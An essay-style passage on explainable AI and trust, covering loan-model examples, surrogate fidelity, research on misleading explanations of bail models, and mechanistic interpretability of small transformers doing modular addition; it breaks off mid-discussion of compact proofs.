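# Can a complete explanation of an AI model justify trusting its decisions?

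## The argument that explaining a whole model supports trust

Many of the AI systems that banks, hospitals and courts use are machine learning models, programs that engineers fit automatically to past examples instead of writing them rule by rule. These models can be very hard to follow. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a common network for classifying images, contains about 50 million learned numbers (its parameters) and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations on a single picture. People who use such a model usually see little besides its inputs and outputs, so researchers call it a black box. The field of explainable AI, or XAI, tries to make these models understandable to people.

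Trust is one of the main reasons researchers give for trying to explain AI models. In its ambitious form, the argument is that if people could see how a model behaves in every case, and not only why it gave one answer, they would have good grounds for trusting it or declining to. This argument contains several claims, and one can be wrong even if the others are right.

### A loan model and the ways to explain it

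Suppose a bank has a model that reads loan applications (income, debts, payment history and so on) and recommends approving or refusing each one. A loan officer sees the recommendation and makes the decision. Call a recommendation right if the model approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. Over 1,000 applicants the model is right 900 times. (A real bank could not count this exactly, since it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Take the figure as given.)

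When the officer asks why the model recommended refusing one applicant, she wants a local explanation, an account of why a model gave one particular output. Perhaps two late payments counted heavily against the applicant and a steady income counted a little in favour. She learns nothing from this about the other 999 applicants. A global explanation is an account of how a model behaves over all its inputs. Pratesi and Guidotti illustrate the difference in *Global vs Local Explanations* with a toy model that recommends whether to play tennis. Their global explanation is a decision tree, a branching chart of questions that covers all the weather the model might be given. If it is sunny, for example, the next question is about humidity, and the model recommends playing only if the humidity is normal. Their local explanation is that the model recommended playing on one occasion because it was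 sunny and the humidity was normal.

A complete explanation is a global explanation that includes everything that affects the model's outputs. Most global explanations are far from complete. For example, "The model mostly weighs debt against income" covers every applicant and may be true, but it omits whatever produces the exceptions. Gilpin and colleagues treat completeness as a matter of degree, and consider an explanation more complete when it lets people anticipate the model's behaviour in more situations. Engineers can always provide the most complete explanation by publishing every parameter and operation.

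A global explanation takes one of three forms. In the first, the bank uses a model simple enough to read, such as a scorecard with a dozen lines of points, so the model is its own explanation. Some credit scoring works roughly like this. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that FICO, the American credit-score company, has trained its models with logistic regression, which gives each factor a fixed weight, and has named interpretability as a reason for the choice.

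If the bank's model is a large network, engineers can build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network and that people read in its place. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network. A surrogate with 95% fidelity on the 1,000 applicants would match the loan model on 950 of them, and an officer who relied on it would wrongly predict the model's recommendation for the other 50. Researchers can also try to give a mechanistic explanation, which describes the computation inside the network that produces its outputs. It might cover which internal parts respond to irregular income and how their signals combine into a refusal.

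### What it means to trust a model

Trusting a model always means trusting it to do something specific. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) uses the word "contract" for the stated behaviour that a person trusts the model to deliver. The officer's contract for the loan model might be "right for at least nine in ten of our usual applicants". "Does not discriminate by race" would be another contract, and the model could meet one without meeting the other. A model is trustworthy with respect to a given contract if it is actually able to meet it.

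A person trusts a model when they believe it will keep its contract and accept the risk that it won't. The officer risks approving an applicant who defaults, while the applicant risks being denied a loan they deserve.

People's trust in a system does not always match its trustworthiness. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) describes a judge who puts great faith in a racist tool for assessing defendants, and an elderly person who will not trust a navigation system that works perfectly well.

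Reliance is acting on a model's output, whatever one believes about the model. An officer whose manager orders her to follow every recommendation relies on the model but may not trust it at all. Appropriate reliance means following right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, which here means following 900 recommendations and rejecting 100. Following wrong outputs is overreliance, and rejecting right ones is underreliance. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) calls these errors overtrust and disuse, and points out that raising or lowering a person's overall trust only reduces one error by increasing the other. A warier officer accepts fewer bad recommendations but also fewer good ones. She needs to be able to spot reasons not to rely on the model in the particular cases where it is wrong.

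Trust is justified when the person has good reasons for it. It is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that the trust would change if the trustworthiness changed. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the user may well be right. But the trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if someone made the model worse and left the interface alone.

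Trust can be justified without being warranted. Suppose the bank's testing department, which has been careful and accurate for years, sends the officer a report that lists the loan model's accuracy as 90%. The department has mixed up its files, and the report describes a different model. By luck, the loan model is also 90% accurate. The officer has excellent reasons to trust the model, so her trust is justified, and her belief about its accuracy is true. But her trust is not warranted, because she would have received the same report and trusted the model just as much if it had been much worse.

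Suppose a colleague has never read a report or counted anything. After two years of working with the model, he feels at ease with it because few of the people it approved have come back to him as defaulters. If the model had been worse, he would have seen more of them and stopped feeling at ease. His trust is warranted because the model's quality causes it. But if someone asks why he trusts the model, he can only say that it feels right, and he has not noticed where that feeling comes from.

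Some philosophers would still call the colleague's trust justified, because a reliable process produced it. The definition used here follows the stricter view, shared by Kästner and colleagues, that the person must have the reasons themselves. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) argue that explainability fosters trust only where it supports trust that is both justified and warranted, and where people then monitor the system less. They add that a causal link does not settle how much trust is right. The colleague's trust could rise and fall with the model's quality and still always be too high.

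### Where the argument came from

The demand for explanation is older than modern neural networks. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, traces it to work in the early 1980s on tutoring programs and expert systems, which applied rules that people had written by hand. Those programs could state their rules, but users still had difficulty because a rule describes what the system does without justifying why it should do that. By the late 1990s, some machine learning researchers were presenting interpretability as a way to win trust.

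The modern version of this argument draws most on *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). The paper distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once in use. The loan officer has to decide whether to trust the prediction for each application, while the bank has to decide whether to trust the model when it considers installing it.

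The usual answer to the bank's problem is validation, which means testing a model's performance on cases like those it will meet in use. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that accuracy on a test set is not enough on its own, because real cases may differ from the test cases and the score may not measure what the institution cares about. The data may also contain clues to the answer that would be absent in practice. In one medical dataset, for example, the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis.

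The LIME method explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, such as a message with some of its words deleted, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The weights indicate which words raised or lowered the output for inputs close to the original. To help people judge whether to trust the model as a whole, a second procedure picks a few explained cases that together cover the features that matter most often, with little repetition.

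The experiments explain a good part of the argument's appeal. One classifier, trained to sort messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism, got 94% of its test messages right. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%, when guessing would give about 50%. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, nearly always on the atheism side. When the researchers removed many such words and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original test but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone choosing by test score would have picked the worse classifier, but crowd workers with no training in machine learning mostly picked the better one after seeing explanations for just six messages.

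In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw explanations and 3 trusted it afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

These results are encouraging but limited. Both flaws were easy to recognise, since anyone knows that snow, for example, is not part of a wolf. The husky test included no good classifier, so it cannot show whether people would still trust a good one after seeing its explanations. Participants also had to infer how the model behaved elsewhere from a few local explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model, and that faithfulness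 near one input does not guarantee faithfulness overall.

Other researchers tried to explain the whole model directly. In *MAGIX* (2017), Puri, Gupta and colleagues agreed that explaining single outputs helps build trust but argued that people also need to understand a model's global behaviour, which they tried to capture in if-then rules. *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (2020) presents readable global models as a way to trust a black box "with more confidence", but warns that they may not fully replicate its reasoning.

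Lipton asked what kind of trust interpretability is supposed to produce. If trust means confidence that the model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model already justifies it and interpretability adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease with things one understands, it may serve no practical purpose. It could instead mean confidence that the model will serve people's real goals when those differ from the goal it was trained on. Lipton gives the example of a crime-forecasting model that people might trust to predict accurately, but not to account for racial bias in its data or for its own role in sending ever more police to the same neighbourhoods.

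The last possibility he considers is willingness to hand over control. For this, it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If the loan officer would also have misjudged all 100 applications that the model gets wrong, the bank loses nothing by letting the model decide, but if she would easily have got them right, the bank should keep her involved in the decisions. A global explanation seems to have the most to offer here, because the model's accuracy is 900 in 1,000 in both situations and so can't distinguish them.

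Samek and Müller (2019) argue in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that explanations support trust by letting people verify how a model reaches its decisions. They compare some models to Clever Hans, a horse famous around 1900 for seeming to do arithmetic, which picked up the answers from its questioners' reactions. One winning entry in an image-recognition competition identified horses partly by a copyright watermark that appeared on many horse photographs, and organisers and participants overlooked this for years. Explaining the model's decision on a single image can expose such a trick. To study a model's behaviour more widely, researchers have grouped the explanations of many images into clusters, each representing one strategy. For the horse classifier they found four: the horse with its rider, the watermark in upright pictures, the watermark in wide ones, and hurdles and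 other riding scenery.

Samek and Müller also observe that explanations usually make people feel better, even people who don't know enough to check them, such as a patient listening to a doctor. They count this as a benefit, but it is also a risk for the argument, because trust is unwarranted if people would feel just as comfortable with a model that didn't work.

By the end of the decade, the link between explanation and trust was nearly a commonplace. Gilpin and colleagues wrote, "In order for humans to trust black-box methods, we need explainability", a sentence that Kästner and colleagues put first in a list of a dozen similar ones. Kästner and colleagues called the shared assumption, that explainability is a suitable means of producing trust, the Explainability-Trust Hypothesis. On their account, the hypothesis is appealing because people have a reason to trust a system if they understand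 how it reaches its outputs and this matches their idea of how good decisions are made. The hypothesis is still in dispute. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) is a meta-analysis of the question, and *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that explainability is unnecessary for any kind of trust that suits AI.

Taken literally, though, the hypothesis is a poor goal, because an explanation that exposes a bad model ought to lower trust. Jacovi and Miller therefore restate the aim as helping people to trust models that can keep a stated contract and to distrust those that cannot.

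### The argument in four premises

With that correction, the argument for explaining whole models runs as follows.

1. A complete explanation of the model can be had.
2. People can understand it.
3. Understanding it shows whether the model will keep its contract.
4. People who see this follow the model's right outputs and reject its wrong ones.

The argument depends on all its premises, so if any of them fails, it does not establish its conclusion. Explanations might still be useful for other purposes.

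The first premise is true in the limited sense that a model is a computer program and its owner can print out every number in it. We have no comparable record of human judgement, and Lipton remarks that the processes by which people decide may be distinct from those by which they explain their decisions. But an explanation shorter than the full printout may not be complete.

That doubt matters because the same explanation must also satisfy the second premise. Some models clearly do satisfy it. An officer with a twelve-line scorecard can work out any applicant's result by hand, so she scores perfectly on simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output for a new input. For larger models, the hope is that people can rely on good summaries and look up details when they need them. Gilpin and colleagues similarly recommend explanations at several levels between the simplest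 and the most complete. They concede that simplicity and completeness conflict, since the most accurate explanations are hard to read and the most readable ones often predict little. Even usually readable formats can grow too large to follow, and Lipton argues that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

The best evidence for the third premise comes from flaws that tests miss. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The data supported this because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have steered asthma patients towards less treatment. The pattern would have counted as correct in tests on cases from the same records, but a doctor who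 read "asthma lowers the risk" would have objected at once. A loan model could have a similar hidden flaw if it learned from a low default rate among customers whom the bank had been quietly helping through bad months.

An officer who sees a flaw in the model has a strong reason to expect that the contract will not hold. But the premise also requires that an officer who understands everything and sees nothing wrong may conclude that it will hold. Philosophers disagree about when such understanding warrants trust, and some hold that testing is enough without it.

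The fourth premise is that people who know where a tool fails will stop using it there, which seems like common sense. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that is no more accurate than a coin flip but whose errors follow a pattern. Once an explanation reveals the pattern, users can tell which outputs to believe, so the model becomes useful even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

The same thing could happen at the bank. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 applicants are self-employed, and 80 of the model's 100 errors fall among them. An officer who learns this and reverses the recommendation in all 120 cases corrects 80 errors and introduces 40, raising the total of right decisions from 900 to 940. If the errors were instead spread evenly, only 12 of the 120 recommendations would be wrong, and reversing them all would leave her with 804 right decisions. Her result depends on whether she can use what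 she understands about the model to identify the cases where it fails, and whether she overrides it only in those cases.

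## Simpler models that stand in for the whole, and what they leave out

The officer needs an account of how the loan model behaves before she can find the cases where it fails. A large network doesn't come with one, but the bank can build a surrogate, a simpler model that she can read instead.

### Building a surrogate

The bank runs the loan model on a sample of applications and records each recommendation. It then fits a small decision tree or set of rules to predict those recommendations, without using data on whether the applicants repaid. Finally, it runs the simpler model and the loan model on new applications and counts how often their outputs match.

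None of this requires looking inside the model, and the applications can be made up. Made-up applications help with a common weakness of decision trees. Each question divides the cases further, so the questions near the bottom may be based on only a few. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) describes how Trepan, a surrogate method from 1996, avoids this by generating extra inputs at random and recording the model's outputs for them.

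Their own method, GLocalX, builds a global explanation out of local ones. It starts with a rule for each of many single decisions, such as "refuse if the applicant is unemployed, at least 25 and asking for no more than 10,000". It then merges them:

1. It looks for the two most similar sets of rules. Similarity is the number of past cases that both sets cover, divided by the number that at least one of them covers.
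2. It merges the pair, widening rules that give the same output and trimming rules that conflict.
3. It keeps the result only if this scores better than leaving the two sets side by side, on a measure that rewards fidelity and short rules. Otherwise it tries the next pair.
4. When no merge helps any more, it discards the rules with the lowest fidelity.

Both kinds of merging lose something. Suppose one rule refuses unemployed applicants over 50 and another refuses applicants over 40 who want more than 5,000. GLocalX takes the wider range for a feature that appears in both rules and drops any feature that appears in only one, which leaves "refuse applicants over 40". The merged rule is shorter, but it also refuses a 45-year-old with a job who wants 3,000, whom neither original rule covered.

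Trimming has the opposite effect and can leave people without a rule that used to cover them. Suppose a rule that refuses people over 25 who want 10,000 or more conflicts with a less faithful rule that approves people over 20 who want more than 8,000. GLocalX shrinks the approval rule to people aged 20 to 25 who want between 8,000 and 10,000. A 22-year-old who wants 15,000 was covered by the approval rule, but now neither rule covers him and he gets a default output.

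Even so, five GLocalX rules matched a neural network on 91.2% of test cases in data about whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, while an ordinary decision tree needed 1,068 rules to reach 91.7%. Merging the local rules also worked much better than pooling them. For one model that sorted criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending, six merged rules matched the model 87.0% of the time, compared with 65.8% for a pool of all 1,515 local rules.

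The test closest to the bank's situation used German credit records. Two rules gave the same recommendation as the model for 78.6% of the test applicants, or 70 people out of 89. Two rules are easy to remember, but they wrongly predicted the model's recommendation for the other 19 people. A tree with 76 rules raised the figure only to 83%.

### What a fidelity score covers

Write *f* for the model, *g* for the surrogate and *D* for the population that the inputs come from. Then

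fidelity = P[ *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) ], where *x* is drawn at random from *D*.

A fidelity score is defined for a particular population, which people often leave out when they quote the score. Suppose the bank's surrogate matches the loan model for 950 of 1,000 applicants, and all 50 mismatches fall among the 100 applicants whose credit history is shorter than two years. Fidelity is 50% for these 100 applicants, and since the model has only two possible outputs, the officer could predict them as well by tossing a coin. Fidelity is 100% for the other 900, so the overall score is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%.

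If the bank opens a branch beside a university and half its applicants now have short histories, the same calculation gives 75%, although neither the model nor the surrogate has changed.

This sort of clustering can easily happen by accident. A decision tree limited to a few splits loses the least fidelity by ignoring patterns that affect few people, so its errors tend to fall on small and unusual groups. The bank can check for this by measuring fidelity separately for each group, but it has to think of the right groups.

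A surrogate can also have high fidelity without explaining anything. If the loan model approves 80% of applicants, the one-line surrogate "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 80%.

Fidelity is also different from accuracy. The loan model classifies 900 applicants correctly. If the 50 mismatches all fall on the model's mistakes, the surrogate classifies 950 correctly, but if they all fall on cases the model got right, it classifies only 850 correctly. Its fidelity is 95% in both cases.

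### Why some mismatch is hard to avoid

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a surrogate completely faithful to the original model would equal it, so people could use the surrogate and discard the original. A surrogate that people still need alongside a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. Rudin adds that if 10% of a surrogate's explanations are wrong and people can't tell which, they cannot know whether to trust the explanations or the model.

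The first part of this seems right. It means surrogates can supply the complete explanation the trust argument needs, but only where the black box was unnecessary. Rudin thinks it often is. American courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to predict rearrest. It takes in more than 130 factors, and Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well.

The second part needs a small qualification. The officer can run both the model and the surrogate on an application, and if the outputs differ, she knows to ignore the surrogate for that applicant. But if they match, she still can't tell whether the model reached its output the same way the surrogate did.

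Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns the point about simplicity into a theorem. The theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a given function. If K(*g*) < K(*f*) − *c*, where *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then *g* and *f* give different outputs for at least one input. If they gave the same output for every input, they would be the same function, so K(*g*) would equal K(*f*), which contradicts the assumption.

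The theorem treats a model purely as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and measures simplicity by program length. Program length is a rough measure of how easily people can understand a program, since a very short program can behave in ways nobody could follow by eye. The theorem also guarantees a mismatch on only one input, which might be one in a billion and might not matter to anyone.

It also doesn't show that large networks can't be explained. K measures how complicated a model's behaviour is, and a network with 50 million parameters may have learned something that a short program reproduces exactly. Rao also shows that such behaviour always has an exact explanation of the same length as the program. But no general procedure can calculate K, so an engineer who fails to find a short surrogate may not know whether one exists.

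A model is easier to explain near one input than as a whole. Any global surrogate can also serve as an explanation of the region around one input, so for a given length, the best local explanation has a worst-case error no larger than that of the best global one, and possibly much smaller. If a credit score barely changes within a small region, a single number describes it well enough there. The officer might therefore get a short and accurate account of each decision even if no short and accurate account of the whole model exists.

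Rao also claims that a simpler explanation must have some average error over the population, but this is false if the population leaves out some inputs. Suppose the surrogate and the loan model differ only on impossible applications, such as one from a 19-year-old with thirty years of payment history. The surrogate could be far simpler than the model and still match it on every real application.

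Another approach gives up on covering everyone with one short explanation and requires each explanation to be exact for the people it covers. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank refusing someone credit because their credit history is no longer than ten years, even though another person with a short history got credit. To prevent this, they require a rule to fit the applicant and to hold without exception in the past data. A later paper, *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023), quotes a rule of this kind for credit data from FICO. The rule covers 594 people with a low external risk score and a low average account age, and the model predicted that all of them would default.

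Rudin and Shaposhnik tested the method on 9,871 applications for home-equity credit. When they left the data in its original numerical form, the rules needed only 2.14 conditions on average and covered an average of 1,020 applications, though a tenth of the rules covered 29 or fewer. The rules are guaranteed to hold only for past data, so one may fail for the next applicant. Rudin and Shaposhnik suggest that many such rules together could represent a whole model, but they leave this to future work, and the list might be very long.

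*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) replies to Rudin that scientists routinely learn from models they know to be false in places, such as a frictionless slope in physics. On this view, an approximate explanation can give real understanding as long as people know where it departs from the truth and test what it implies. Oh also argues that a readable model is a simplification of the world, so anyone who accepts its imperfect match with the world should be willing to accept a surrogate's imperfect match with a black box.

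Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on images of pancreatic tissue. Explanations of the best model drew attention to nerve structures and to two cell types other than the insulin-producing cells that researchers usually focus on. The explanations also led the team to suspect that fat cells lie closer to the pancreas's hormone-producing clusters in people with diabetes. They measured the distances and confirmed this after controlling for age, sex and body mass.

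This is a good defence of approximate explanations in science, but it helps the loan officer less. The diabetes finding would stand even if the explanations had misdescribed the model, because the team checked it against tissue. The officer, though, needs to know about the model itself. If she relies on a surrogate, it may misdescribe the model, and the model's predictions may also be wrong. A readable model leaves her with only the second worry. Oh says explicitly that the argument is about understanding natural phenomena, and concedes that it relies mainly on one case and sets no measurable standard for how far an explanation may depart from the truth.

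Still, the demand that people know where an explanation fails is useful for the bank. The officer learns much more from "matches the model except for applicants with short credit histories" than from "95% fidelity".

### The right outputs from the wrong features

Rudin thinks a more important problem is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that this does not follow, because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate may use race to imitate a model that does not. Rudin therefore prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

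The opposite mistake is also possible. None of the six rules that Setzu and colleagues extracted from their model for predicting reoffending includes race. Yet 70% of the defendants covered by the "will reoffend" rules were African American, compared with 50% of those covered by the other rules. The rules alone don't show whether the model used race or only features correlated with it.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed in *How do I fool you?* that a surrogate can hide a model's use of a forbidden feature even when its fidelity is perfect. For example, two features might always have the same value in the population, though people consider one acceptable and the other off limits. If the model outputs 1 whenever the off-limits feature is zero or more, and the surrogate outputs 1 whenever the acceptable feature is zero or more, their outputs match on every real case and fidelity is 100%. An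 engineer could expose the difference by making up an input in which the two features have different values, but a test on real cases will never include such an input.

Real features seldom match this closely. A second theorem covers the case where a readable surrogate can only approximately reconstruct the forbidden features from the permitted ones, much as a postcode can indicate race. Such a surrogate can still have high fidelity.

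Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether this would mislead people who knew the subject. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with how American judges decide whether to release defendants on bail. The data covered about 32,000 defendants, with 37 features each. The students first marked which features a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender topped the list to leave out, while previous jail time and failures to appear in court topped the list to use.

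The researchers built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring jail time and missed court dates. It was 83.28% accurate. They made it a readable set of rules so that they could show it directly to some students and ask what they thought of it, knowing how it worked. Then they built three surrogates that had very similar fidelity but differed in whether they included these features.

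The main experiment tested whether 41 of the students would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it. Each saw either the model or one surrogate, along with its fidelity and a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

| What the students saw | Race and gender included | Jail time and missed court dates included | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
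| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the approved features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The model was the same in every row. The students' trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, and their written reasons confirm this. Most of the students who saw a surrogate without those features trusted a model that their classmates rejected. Their trust was unwarranted because it was based on which features the surrogate used.

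With 41 students spread over four conditions, each percentage rests on about ten people, so the exact figures mean little. Still, chance can't easily explain the gap between roughly 10% and 70% or more. The participants were also students rather than judges, and no model was going to be deployed. Lakkaraju and Bastani made the surrogates misleading on purpose, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary surrogates mislead by accident. But it does show that people could not identify a misleading surrogate from its fidelity score, because the three scores differ by less than two percentage points.

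The second row of the table gives surrogates some support. A surrogate that included race and gender led to almost the same level of trust as the model itself, as a good explanation should. Letting people ask questions may also help. The remaining six students used an interactive tool that could show, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. That is encouraging, but six people are far too few to settle whether such tools help.

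### Checking explanations against each other

If fidelity can't identify the right explanation, another check is needed. Nobody knows how a black box really works, so its explanation can't be compared with the truth. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) proposes checking instead whether different explanation methods agree. Scientists often trust a result more when several instruments with different weaknesses produce it, and the same reasoning might apply here.

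The proposal has two stages. Each method must first pass a test on its own, by giving similar explanations for similar models and different explanations for clearly different ones. Comparing methods makes sense only after they pass. Methods with the same purpose should then give matching explanations of the same model, within some tolerance, and different explanations when they are applied to different models. This last condition is meant to catch methods that agree regardless of which models they are applied to.

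Popular methods have failed both stages. Some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most, looked very similar for trained networks and networks with random parameters. In some studies, LIME has rarely agreed with SHAP, another method that assigns each feature a share of the credit for an output.

Failing the tests is therefore informative, but it is less clear what passing them would show. Schuster and Boge say that methods can agree and all be wrong. Their study is conceptual, and they leave it to future experiments to measure how strongly passing the tests correlates with being correct. Anyone using the tests must also decide how much disagreement to tolerate and find a way to compare explanations as different as a heat map and a list of rules.

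The bail surrogates show both the value and the limits of the proposal. Anyone who saw all three would notice that only one includes race and gender, and would have reason to doubt them but wouldn't know which to believe. If they saw only the two that leave out race and gender, they would find that the two agreed on that point, even though both are misleading. Finding out which features the model really uses requires experimenting on the model or looking at the computation inside it.

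## How far networks can be explained from the inside

An officer at the bank could read all of the loan model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and still have no idea why it refused an applicant. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* says that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each neuron performs simple arithmetic, but don't understand why the arithmetic produces the behaviour people see.

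A mechanistic explanation divides the network into parts and gives each part a function. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) requires it to state both the algorithm the network follows and where in the network each step happens. An engineer might claim, for example, that one group of neurons in the loan model measures how irregular an applicant's income is. A surrogate can't support this claim, because it imitates only the outputs. But the engineer can test the claim on the network itself by forcing those neurons to the values they would have for a steady income. If she is right, the model should now recommend approving some applicants with irregular incomes, and its recommendations for people with steady incomes should stay the same. Researchers also use a blunter test called ablation, in which they remove a part or replace it with something simpler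 and see how much worse the network performs.

### A network that adds on a circle

The network that researchers have explained most thoroughly from the inside is very small. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the networks behind today's language models, to do modular addition. Given two whole numbers from 0 to 112, it had to give the remainder of their sum after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Hours on a clock add the same way, with 12 in place of 113.

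There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. At first it memorised these and got most other pairs wrong. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, so it must have learned a general method. Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the weights:

1. The network places each number on a circle. On a circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network uses five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
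2. It combines the positions of *a* and *b* into the position of *a* + *b*, using the school identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and the matching one for sines.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This equals 1, its highest possible value, when *c* is the right answer.
4. It adds up the results from the five circles and outputs the *c* with the highest total.

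The network needs several circles because a wrong answer can score well on one of them. On the circle with frequency 14, an answer that is off by one scores 0.71, compared with 1 for the right answer. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the answer that is off by one scores about −2.

Nobody designed this method, and it would be easy to imagine a pattern like this where none exists, so the explanation needs testing. The formula in step 3, summed over the five circles, accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the network's loss (a measure of its prediction error) rose sharply. When they removed everything except those five, the loss fell by 70%, so the parts the explanation left out had been making the predictions slightly worse. They also replaced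 433 of the 512 neurons with the simple formulas the explanation gives for them, which raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change accuracy.

Even this explanation has gaps. The other 79 neurons fit the formulas less closely. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out a bigger gap. The 2023 analysis established that the neuron layer produces the values the algorithm requires, but not how, so that layer remained a black box. Nanda and colleagues also say that the analysis took a great deal of manual work on a network that performs a single task with a single mechanism.

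A similar network may also do the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some used the method above, called the Clock. Others, which lacked the adjustable attention that transformers normally have, also placed the numbers on circles but then took the midpoint between them. On a twelve-hour clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and so do 12 and 4. The midpoint of each pair lies towards 2. All pairs that add up to 4 have midpoints on the line from 2 to 8, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. This method is called the Pizza because the regions around these lines look like slices.

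Unlike the Clock, the Pizza cannot distinguish between the sums of pairs on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because every such pair has its midpoint at the centre. The network compensates by using several circles on which different pairs are opposite. With only one circle left in place, a Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles got them all right. The Pizza network's outputs were also evidence that it used the Pizza method. On a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

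If a bank retrains its loan model, last year's explanation of the model may no longer be true, even if accuracy stays the same. Its engineers would have to check the explanation again.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, disagree that Clock and Pizza are really different algorithms. They compare both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result in number theory. For example, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. On their account, each neuron in these networks responds to a set of answers that are roughly equivalent, much as numbers with the same remainder are, and the network finds the right answer by combining several such sets. They found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza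 networks and other networks with up to four layers.

Both groups can be right, since two programs can follow the same plan and differ in detail. The level of description people need depends on their question. The shared plan explains why all these networks can add. But predicting which sums a damaged or badly trained network will get wrong requires knowing that the Pizza algorithm handles opposite numbers poorly, a detail the plan leaves out.

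### From an explanation to a proved score

Ablation tests produce many separate numbers, and it is hard to say how good an explanation has to be overall. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed the more demanding test of using the explanation to prove that the model achieves a certain accuracy.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of all inputs. They work by paying more attention to larger numbers and then copying whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a 40 gets over 200,000 times as much attention as a 30.

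A proof in this setting has two parts. One is a calculation that takes the network's weights and returns a number *b*. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, accuracy is at least *b*. The simplest calculation runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but it takes an enormous number of steps and uses no understanding of the network. A good explanation allows a shorter calculation by showing why many inputs don't need separate checks. But wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume that the missing part takes whatever value would lower accuracy the most.

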